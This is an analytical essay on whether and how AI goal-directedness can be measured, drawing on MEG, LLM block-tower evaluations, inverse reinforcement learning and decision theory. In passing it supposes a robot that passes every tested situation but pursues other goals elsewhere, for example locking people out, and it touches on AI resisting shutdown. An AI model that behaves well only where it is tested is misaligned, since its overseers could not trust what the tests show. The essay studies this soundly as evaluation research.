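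In the other experiment, the policies took random actions some of the time. Both scores fell toward zero as the share of random actions grew, as they should. But when that share was only 10%, MEG was 2.4 for the goal the designers had used to build the agent and 26.1 for the best predictor of its behavior that the search found. The gap may exist because a soft-optimal agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these policies were as likely to step off the cliff by accident as to make a harmless detour.

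### The choice of variables

The twitching robot shows how much MEG depends on what the utility function is about. If the utility function can be about the robot's own movements, a robot that has two commands and always twitches gets the highest possible score, $3 \log 2 \approx 2.08$ over three steps. If the utility function can only be about whether somebody pulls the plug, which twitching doesn't affect, the robot scores 0.

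MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every policy without randomness gets the maximum MEG score with respect to its own actions if enough utility functions are allowed. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. MEG avoids Shah's trivial result only because someone chooses variables that leave out the system's actions, though MacDermott and colleagues note that penalizing complicated utility functions is another option. This choice of variables is the kind of outside information that Sen thought every judgment of consistency needs.

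Choosing the wrong variable can also make the score too low. If a mouse always goes left because there is a heater there, it gets the cheese half the time, so its MEG is 0 with respect to cheese but 0.69 with respect to warmth. An investigator who didn't think of the heater would conclude that the mouse was wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

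Calculating MEG also requires access to the environment. A record of what the system did isn't enough, because the algorithm depends on what other policies would have achieved, and somebody has to be able to run them to find out. That is easy in a grid but would be hard for an AI system that trades on a stock exchange. In large environments, the calculation may also take too long to be practical.

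MEG is also limited because it compares goals only with chance. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one gets the maximum score with respect to temperature, even though Orseau and colleagues find it a borderline case. This score shows that the thermostat's behavior isn't random, but not that the goal explains it better than the rule "if it's cold, start heating" does.

### Willingness and ability

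A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Its MEG is 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures mix up these two explanations, and they propose to measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has. The group includes Shah and one of the authors of MEG. Their formula is

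$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

A score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A system with weak abilities can still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimate performance at full ability by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For a 9 cm block that is 0.9 cm, and averaging nine measurements reduces it to 0.3 cm, so a model with the goal of building the tallest tower should measure repeatedly.

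The calculation for this task has three steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors over many attempts.
2. Take the blocks from the tower task, add errors drawn from that record to their true heights, and pick the two blocks that then seem tallest.
3. Repeat step 2 10,000 times. The average true height of the resulting towers is what the model could achieve by measuring as carefully as it did in step 1.

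Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If a model could reach 18 cm but its towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

In a second task, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires reasoning but no measuring. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with noisy measurements. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and each part, with three, four and five blocks. Much more capable models have appeared since.

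Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short in the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build.

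Everitt and colleagues found that telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

An alternative explanation is that models get worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the task themselves, so length can't be the whole explanation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks and in a separate test of whether a model rebuilds a fallen tower. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait, although all the evidence comes from stacking blocks.

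It is less clear that the trait is willingness. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish a model with a weak goal from one with a competing goal, and people worried about AI risk most want to find competing goals.

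*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goals. The researchers changed an agent's environment in ways that left the task equally difficult. The agent coped well with these changes, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected it. The researchers combined these tests with probes of the agent's internal states.

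Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a looser measure for deciding how much oversight an AI system needs. Their protocol, FIT-Eval, asks evaluators to rate the system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose, or keeping to a goal despite distractions
- foresight about consequences
- volition, or starting things without a prompt
- commitment to a plan over time
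- coherence between its reasons and its actions

The average corresponds to one of five levels, and the highest starts at 3.6. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision averages about 3.0, which is in the second-highest level.

Unlike MEG, FIT-Eval doesn't require a utility function or a model of the environment, so an auditor could apply it to a commercial product. But it loses the distinction between willingness and ability, because foresight and coherence are largely abilities. The average can also hide the lack of a goal. A system rated 0 for purpose, meaning purely reactive behavior, and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract assistant. Chiappetta and Mahari present FIT-Eval as a proposal that still needs validation, and they haven't yet shown that different evaluators would give similar ratings.

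### Absent cheese, narrow goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one variation, there is no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed toward anything beyond its influence. This misreads the score, which is 0 here. When all policies have the same average utility, the only soft-optimal policy is the random one, and it predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score possible in this situation, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true,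 but it means that MEG is uninformative in this case rather than too permissive.

They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and they suspect the score depends on how we set up the model. If the utility function is about whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the score is again 0. If it is about the direction from which the mouse enters, the score can be positive. So the setup matters, but only through the choice of variables, which MacDermott and colleagues had already identified as a weakness.

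Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could deal with such cases, but it doesn't seem to help. When every policy performs equally well, actual, random and full-ability performance are all the same, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The absent cheese does reveal a different gap in MEG, which is that the score leaves out beliefs, and Dennett considers these as important as desires. Suppose the mouse smells cheese behind a wall and runs toward it, but the smell comes from an empty wrapper. This is easy to explain from the intentional stance, because the mouse wants cheese and wrongly believes there is some. But MEG calculates utilities from what would really happen, so the mouse scores 0 with respect to cheese. Orseau and colleagues' method can handle this case in principle, because it allows agents to have an imperfect model of their environment.

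A stronger objection is that the same behavior can fit both a broad and a narrow description of a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could tell a goal from a version of it with one more condition attached. If the player wins every match within an hour, the results fit both descriptions.

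This problem arises in practice. In CliffWorld, the policy was optimal for reaching any of four squares, but a function that rewarded only the nearest ones predicted it better. When a system's behavior fits both a broad and a narrow description of its goal, MEG tends to score the narrower description higher, because success at a harder goal is stronger evidence.

An experimenter can test any two descriptions of a goal against each other by creating a situation where they predict different behavior. She could block the nearest squares, or put brie at one end of the corridor and cheddar at the other. She can't do this for every possible description, because there is always another condition to add. But she may not need to if she wants to know whether an AI system will resist being switched off, since many of the finer distinctions don't affect the answer.

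The last variation adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese, see what the other decides, and move. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that because each decision depends on the other, the diagram of causes contains a loop, and MEG assumes there are no loops. They consider methods from game theory for separating the decisions, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of options.

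The loop comes partly from how the example is described. In the example, the mice also decide simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's decision and there is no loop. If the mice take turns, each one reacts to an earlier move, so there is no loop either. An investigator can then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and calculate MEG as before.

This works only while the second mouse keeps the same habits. If it learns from the first mouse's behavior, running a different policy, as the algorithm requires, also changes how the second mouse acts. The first mouse might even walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and an observer who stopped watching too early would think it didn't want the cheese. So the score always depends on which companions the mouse has. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, which often deal with people and other AI systems that adapt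 to them.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a system fits a modeling framework, and that anyone who looks for intentional behavior will find it. The first claim is right, but it doesn't make the scores arbitrary. Once we have chosen the variables and the environment, anyone can check how well a proposed goal predicts the system's behavior, and may find that it predicts poorly. The second claim is too strong, since the triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device and random policies get a MEG of 0.

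### From past behavior to new situations

Shah raised a different problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay that explains agency in Dennett's terms. If being an agent just means that the intentional stance predicts a system well, Shah wrote, then AI risk isn't really about agency. The worry is that a system will do something new and disastrous after its release. The stance may have predicted the system well in every situation so far, but none of those involved human extinction, so we need another reason to expect it to keep working.

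jbkjr replied that we can require a description of a system's goals to predict new situations as well as familiar ones. To find such a description, we would need assumptions about how the system works inside and what its training favors. In jbkjr's view, those assumptions add to the intentional stance and don't replace it, and Shah agreed.

MEG has the same problem because it only measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when those situations do. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate real goals from those that only happen to fit the observed behavior, but they leave this to future work.

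Judging a goal by how well it predicts behavior therefore answers part of the skeptic's challenge. A utility function over variables chosen in advance may predict badly, so a good prediction is evidence of something. But this answer replaces the question of whether a system has a goal with the question of how well a goal predicts certain variables in certain situations. Few people would mind that for a thermostat, but the original question still matters for an AI system, because people hoped to use the answer to predict what the system will do outside the tests.

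Rajcic and Søgaard mention a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. If all the cheese in the grid is yellow and nothing else is, "it wants cheese" and "it wants yellow things" predict the same moves, so they get the same score. They make different predictions about white cheese, but we can't observe which is right until there is some in the grid.

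## Can choices separate caring about outcomes from caring about how they come about?

An experimenter can put white cheese in the mouse's grid to learn whether the mouse was after cheese or something yellow. It is harder to learn whether the mouse only wants to have the cheese or also cares how it gets it. This difference matters for AI risk because the usual argument that a system will protect itself and gather resources is much weaker for a system that cares mainly about how it acts, such as one that cares about acting only with permission.

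We can state the hypothesis that an agent cares only about outcomes precisely. Write $e(h)$ for the end state of a history $h$, and $\sim$ for indifference. The agent cares only about outcomes if it is indifferent between any two histories with the same end state:

$$e(h) = e(h') \;\Rightarrow\; h \sim h'$$

If a utility function $U$ represents the agent's preferences over histories, this means that $U(h) = u(e(h))$ for some function $u$ of end states alone.

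One pair of histories is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the experimenter needs more than a single choice between them, because an indifferent agent still has to pick one. The experimenter can add a small bonus to the history the agent turned down and offer the choice again. If the agent values the bonus and still turns that history down, it strictly prefers the other one, and the hypothesis is false.

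### Three steps left or right

Suppose a robot stands in a long corridor and takes three steps, each to the left or to the right. There are eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. The robot's final position depends only on how many of the steps were to the right, so there are four end states. There are 4! = 24 strict rankings of the end states and 8! = 40,320 of the histories.

If the robot can go anywhere and takes RRL, its behavior fits the six rankings that put "two rights" at the top. A single run can't refute the hypothesis, because some ranking always puts the robot's end state first. Suppose a barrier then prevents the robot from starting to the right. A robot that ranks "two rights" first will take LRR. If it takes LLL instead, it has chosen RRL over LLL in the first run and LLL over LRR in the second. Since RRL and LRR have the same end state, no strict ranking of the four end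 states fits both choices.

This refutation depends on describing the end state by the robot's position alone. The robot might also leave a scuff mark on the side where it takes its first step, or keep a log of its movements. The table shows the effect of including these in the end state. The last column gives the share of the 40,320 rankings of histories that fit the hypothesis. A ranking fits if histories with the same end state are adjacent, because a tie-breaking habit could then explain their order.

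| What the end state includes | End states | Strict rankings of end states | Rankings of histories that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | 4 | 24 | 2% |
| position and scuff mark | 6 | 720 | 7% |
| position and full log | 8 | 40,320 | 100% |

The robot's two choices contradict each other under the first description but not under the other two. If the end state includes a full log, the hypothesis rules out no choices, because no two histories have the same end state. Economists avoid this by fixing the list of outcomes beforehand, but as Sen argued, the choices themselves don't show which list to use.

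Experiments can help a little. If we suspect the robot cares about the scuff mark, we can wipe the floor before the run ends. A robot that only wants a clean floor at the end should then be indifferent about its first step, unlike a robot that cares which way it set off. This works only for traces we have thought of, and the robot's own memory is a trace we can't easily erase without changing the robot.

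### Delivering a parcel

A more practical example is a robot that has carried twenty parcels from a mailroom to an office, always through the east corridor. The west corridor is open and just as long. At least three hypotheses fit this record:

- **Delivery:** the robot wants the parcel on the desk and goes east out of habit.
- **East route:** the robot wants to deliver the parcel through the east corridor and would rather not deliver it than go another way.
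- **Courtesy:** the robot wants the parcel on the desk, but it leaves the last free corridor for people.

More trips under the same conditions won't help, but changing the conditions will.

| Situation | Delivery | East route | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the west corridor now uses less battery power | goes west | goes east | goes west |
| the east corridor is closed | goes west | waits | waits |
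| the east corridor is closed and a north corridor opens | goes west or north | waits | goes west or north |
| a porter offers to take the parcel through the west corridor | accepts | refuses | accepts |

The saving in battery power works like the bonus. Varying it also lets us measure how much the robot values the route, since a robot with only a mild preference for the east corridor will give it up for a large enough saving. Closing the corridor separates the delivery robot from the other two. To tell those two apart, we have to add an option to the menu, as in Sen's story of the guest who leaves the last apple. If a robot turns down the porter even when the porter would go east, it probably cares about who does the carrying.

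### A preference that passes every test

Suppose the robot behaves in every test as the delivery hypothesis predicts. Many preferences over histories still fit. Let $T$ be the set of situations we have tested, and consider

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} u(e(h)) & \text{if } h \text{ begins with a situation in } T \\ v(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ can be anything. A robot with this utility function delivers parcels by any available route in the tested situations. Elsewhere it might insist on the east corridor or lock people out of the building. Each new test adds a situation to $T$, but there are always others.

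Even if we could test every possible situation, we couldn't rule out the preference over histories in Shah's proof, which gives 1 only to histories in which the robot does what it would in fact do. This preference depends on how an outcome comes about. If the robot would in fact go west, a delivery through the west corridor gets 1 and a delivery through the east corridor gets 0, although the parcel ends up on the desk both times. The bonus test can't rule out this preference either, because the bonus is part of the history. If the robot switches to the east route when we add a bonus there, the preference gives 1 to going east and collecting the bonus.

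So choices can refute the claim that a robot cares only about outcomes, or that it has a particular preference about routes that we described in advance. But they can't refute the claim that it has some preference over histories. To make that claim testable, we have to exclude some preferences before we observe the robot's choices. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed allowing only reasonable preferences, only preferences about states, or only preferences that are simple to describe.

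### Allowing only reasonable distinctions

Broome proposed the restriction to reasonable preferences in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Filipović describes two versions of it in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024). In the first, two outcomes count as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the second, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between outcomes without such a difference. Broome treats these as essentially the same condition and calls such a difference a justifier. If it is cowardly to stay home after turning down the mountains, cowardice makes that outcome worse, so Maurice may count it separately.

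Under this rule, delivering the parcel by the east corridor is a different outcome if that corridor runs past a room where people are asleep. If the corridors don't differ in any way worth caring about, the two deliveries are the same outcome, and a robot that gives up a bonus to go east is irrational.

It is hard to decide what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would stay home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to go to them. It isn't clear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying home. Filipović also describes Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat stock to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of certain stocks when certain others are on offer. If Maurice's feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is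 hard to explain why Herb's hatred doesn't. But Maurice could fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him if it doesn't count.

Mamou (2018) argues in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that decision theory already assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent. Decision theory does not address whether that description is legitimate, so we need a separate theory for that. Filipović replies that relevance to the agent excludes very little, since the pairings are highly relevant to Herb.

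Another of Mamou's examples shows how little choices reveal about where to draw the distinctions. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She goes to the mountains instead of staying home because she loves skiing, and she visits Rome instead of the mountains because she loves the city. But she stays home instead of visiting Rome, because in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed home. Maurice's choices make sense if "staying home" covers two outcomes, while Mauricette's make sense if "visiting Rome" does. An observer who saw only the choices would know that some option needs splitting, but not which one.

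Broome's rule has a more serious defect for AI systems. It specifies which preferences a rational agent may have, but an investigator wants to know which preferences a system actually has. People worry about AI systems partly because they might have goals that nobody would consider reasonable. If the investigator treats both deliveries as the same outcome because no sensible agent would distinguish them, she will record the robot's refusal of the bonus as a mistake and overlook its preference for the east corridor.

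Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules such as transitivity hold only in some domains. This is close to what economists do with purchases. It gives a plausible result for Herb, because a share of Fiat brings the same return whatever else is for sale. But an investigator using this approach has to know which domain she is studying, and it isn't obvious that delivering parcels is more like buying shares than like being a guest at dinner.

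### Utility over states only

The second restriction is to let utility depend on states and not on histories. Ngo's traveler who pays to go around in a circle violates a simple version of it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, use a more flexible version. At each step, a reward function gives the system a number. The reward is Markov if the number depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on anything earlier. The system maximizes the total,

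$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent with a Markov reward may care about more than the end state, because rewards add up along the way. If we subtract a point for every step a robot takes on a wet floor, it will prefer a dry route to the same desk. A Markov reward can therefore express preferences about process that we can score one step at a time.

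Other process preferences can't be expressed as a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who wants to write a reward function that will get a learner to do a task. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, there are cases in which no Markov reward works. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

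We can see why in a small example. Suppose the parcel robot should go out through one corridor and come back through the other. Let $a_E$ and $a_W$ be the rewards for going out by the east and west corridors, and $b_E$ and $b_W$ the rewards for coming back by them. For the mixed trips to beat the others, we need

$$a_E + b_W > a_E + b_E \quad \text{and} \quad a_W + b_E > a_W + b_W$$

The first inequality requires $b_W > b_E$ and the second requires $b_E > b_W$, so no choice of rewards works.

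A more lenient task has a partial solution. Suppose any trip is acceptable except one that uses the west corridor both ways. If we give the robot one point each time it uses the east corridor, every acceptable trip scores higher than the unacceptable one. But using the east corridor both ways earns two points, while using each corridor once earns only one. If we make the three acceptable trips score the same, the unacceptable one gets that score too.

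The first problem disappears if the state includes which corridor the robot used on the way out. Coming back after going out east is then a different state from coming back after going out west, and we can reward the two differently. So even with the restriction to states, we still have to decide, as before, how much of the past to include in the description of the present.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. They compare each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in exactly one action, write each comparison as a linear inequality in the rewards, and solve the inequalities together. They applied this method to random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies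 became less alike.

A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. An investigator who fits a reward separately in each environment could conclude that the system's goal has changed, even though the system is doing the same task in both.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express three further classes of tasks: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the parcel robot has a modal task if it must always keep a way to turn back. Preferences about what the agent could do resemble those of Sen's ascetic, who cares about what else he could have done.

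The restriction to states therefore has a real effect, but it excludes too much. We can explain in one sentence what the robot that alternates corridors is trying to do, but no reward that depends only on its position and action can express it.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

If we accept this restriction anyway, we can ask how much behavior reveals about the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward an agent is maximizing from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found that this set is usually large, a problem they called degeneracy.

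Suppose a robot lives in three rooms in a row. It always moves right until it reaches room 3, and then it stays there. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let the robot receive a reward at each step for the room it is in. All of these rewards make its behavior optimal:

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | What the robot would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | it wants to be in room 3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | it likes room 2 almost as much |
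| 0 | −5 | 1 | it hates room 2 but crosses it to reach room 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | it doesn't care where it is |

After discounting, the robot in the third row loses 4.5 by crossing room 2 and gains 8.1 by staying in room 3 afterwards. It behaves the same as a robot that likes room 2, so we can't tell from this layout how it values the rooms it passes through. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but a wide margin isn't evidence that the robot has that reward.

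Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for a reward that depends only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ gives them when the agent takes action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy. So the condition requires the policy to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Setting every reward to 0 always satisfies it.

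Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why we can't identify an agent's reward from its behavior. The first, representational unidentifiability, is that some rewards differ only in their zero point and unit, as utility functions can. Amin and Singh consider this harmless. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is that the environment may not give the agent a chance to show what it prefers. An experimenter who can rearrange the environment can eliminate this second problem.

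The experimenter could first let the robot choose which of the three rooms to stay in, to find out which it likes best and which least. Suppose these are room 3 and room 1. She then offers a choice between staying in room 2 forever and a gamble that puts the robot in room 3 forever with probability $p$ and in room 1 forever otherwise. As with the pear between the quince and the apple, the value of $p$ at which the robot switches is the reward of room 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each choice can halve the range in which the switch must lie, so ten choices locate it to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transitions between states needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments.

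This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to read goals from behavior, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, and its reward must depend only on the state and stay the same throughout. Even then, the experiments can't rule out a constant reward. Every action is optimal under a constant reward, so an agent that doesn't care about anything could act exactly as an agent with a goal would. After a hundred experiments, we can call that an implausible coincidence only if we assume something about how indifferent agents behave, for instance that they act at random.

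A little randomness in an agent's choices can help an observer infer its reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents with entropy regularization, which choose more randomly when their options differ less in value, much like the soft-optimal policies behind MEG. How often such an agent picks the worse option indicates how much worse it is. The paper shows that we can recover the reward up to a constant if we see the agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that in a single environment the ambiguity remains, even if a person helps the machine learn the reward.

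Some differences between rewards never show up in the best policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that we can add to any reward function a term of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. The function $\Phi$, called a potential, can assign any number to each state. Designers add such terms, a practice called reward shaping, because they can make learning much faster.

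Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 1 in the east corridor and 0 everywhere else. The parcel robot gains a point when it enters the corridor and loses it when it leaves. A trip that ends at the desk has the same total as before, whichever way the robot went. If the robot kept the point, it could collect more by going in and out of the corridor repeatedly. The paper traces some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that don't have this form, and proves that no other form is safe in every environment.

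So a program could contain an explicit reward for entering the east corridor and still, once it has learned to act optimally, behave just like a program rewarded only for delivery. This doesn't contradict Amin and Singh's result, because they consider only rewards for being in a state, and the shaping term rewards moving from one state to another. But their result doesn't extend to all Markov rewards.

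### Simple explanations and bad planning

These results all assume that the agent acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, which can look like preferences about the route. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe two walkers looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and ends up eating donuts. Beth takes a longer path to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

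Beth may care only about where she eats, but take a long route to a cafe because she knows she would give in to temptation if she passed the donuts on the shorter one. Or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on the long route without knowing it was closed. Someone who assumed that she plans perfectly and knows everything might instead conclude that she enjoys long walks. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips to the cafe and asked them to rate explanations, people rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

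Evans and colleagues' computer model infers preferences, false beliefs and weakness for temptation together. Given three trips, two that ended at a donut store and one at the cafe, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The first model could reach the better explanation only because Evans and colleagues had specified which kinds of mistakes to include in it.

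The obvious general rule for choosing between such explanations is to prefer the simplest one. This seems to deal with the preference that passes every test. "The robot wants the parcel on the desk" is much shorter than a description that lists all the tested situations and adds a different goal for the rest. This gives us some reason to expect the robot to deliver parcels in a building where we haven't tested it.

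Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring simple explanations of behavior isn't enough to separate what an agent wants from how well it plans. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. If we don't restrict the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy.

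To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Several absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair that fits:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for all others |
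| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for all others |

The argument is short. From any pair that fits, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. So the absurd pair's complexity is at most

$$K(p, R) + c$$

where $K(p, R)$ is the complexity of the sensible pair and $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The second row is essentially Shah's construction, and putting it in the form of a short program doesn't make it any more informative.

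Preferring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If the parcel robot's behavior fits a good planner with the goal of delivering parcels, it also fits a planner with the goal of not delivering them that always picks the worst action for that goal. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the goal and another to the planner.

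Suppose the robot keeps using the east corridor after the west corridor becomes shorter. It may care which way it goes and plan well, or it may care only about delivering the parcel and fail to consider the west corridor. If we have seen it use the west corridor for other errands, the second explanation is hard to believe, but that assumes a robot that knows about a corridor on one errand will consider it on another. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative assumptions and argue that observation can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since their judgments of each other's motives often agree.

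How much this matters depends on what we want to know. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we know the entire policy, so the absurd pairs predict the same behavior as the sensible one. For example, a robot that hates deliveries but always acts against its preferences will still deliver parcels. If we know only part of the policy, simplicity can still help us guess the rest.

The difference matters when someone changes the planner. If developers gave the backward robot a better planner and kept its reward, it would stop delivering parcels. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to give people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone who acts on an inferred reward without assumptions about the planner can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

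### What the system would have done otherwise

In an exchange with a critic, Shah granted that calling a system an expected utility maximizer is no longer an empty claim if we know its counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would have done in situations that didn't arise. The three-step robot shows why this helps. Suppose we know which history the robot would take from every possible pair, rather than only what it did in one run. There are 28 pairs, so there are about 268 million possible patterns of choice. Only 40,320 of them, about one in 6,700, fit a strict ranking of the histories.

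If the robot would choose RRL over LLL, LLL over LRR, and LRR over RRL, for instance, then no strict ranking fits its choices. They fail even the lenient standard that allows the robot to care about the whole route.

Researchers who study AI systems are better placed than economists to get such data, because they can often save a program's state and run copies from that state with different menus. Economists can't return a shopper to the moment before a purchase and change the prices.

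But the figure of one in 6,700 holds only if we can ignore the barriers that determine which paths are open. If the robot can see a barrier, taking RRL with a barrier in view is a different history from taking RRL without one. If every menu has its own arrangement of barriers, no history appears on two menus, and all 268 million patterns fit. Counterfactual choices are informative only if we decide that some differences between situations don't matter to the robot, and Broome, Sen and the economists each made this decision in their own way.

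Shah kept his main conclusion for a related reason. The argument he opposed was about AI in general, and we can't work out what a system would do in particular cases just from the premise that it is intelligent. We can learn some of this by testing a system that already exists, but only in situations we are able to set up. For example, every copy of the parcel robot may go west when we close the east corridor, but that doesn't show us what the robot would do in a building where it holds the keys.

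## Does being open to exploitation show anything about goals?

Whether an agent has lost anything in a series of trades depends on what it cares about, which is what researchers are trying to find out. They can't set up every situation, so they might hope to learn enough from the trades. An agent that pays to trade in a circle, ending up with what it started with, seems to have incoherent preferences, and an agent that never loses this way seems to know what it wants. The same problem applies to the stronger argument, made by writers such as Omohundro and Yudkowsky, that very capable AI will avoid such losses and will therefore look like an expected utility maximizer.

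### What a money pump assumes

The basic fruit pump fails against an agent that looks ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson builds a version that works on such agents, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It holds an apple, and a trader announces three offers in advance:

1. The agent may pay a penny to keep its apple, which ends the trading.
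2. If it refuses, it may swap the apple for a pear, which also ends the trading.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap the apple for a quince or keep the apple for free.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take the quince. Refusing the pear would therefore leave it with a quince, so it would take the pear. Refusing to pay the penny would then leave it with a pear, and it would rather have the apple and one penny less, so it pays. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it knows it wouldn't refuse them all.

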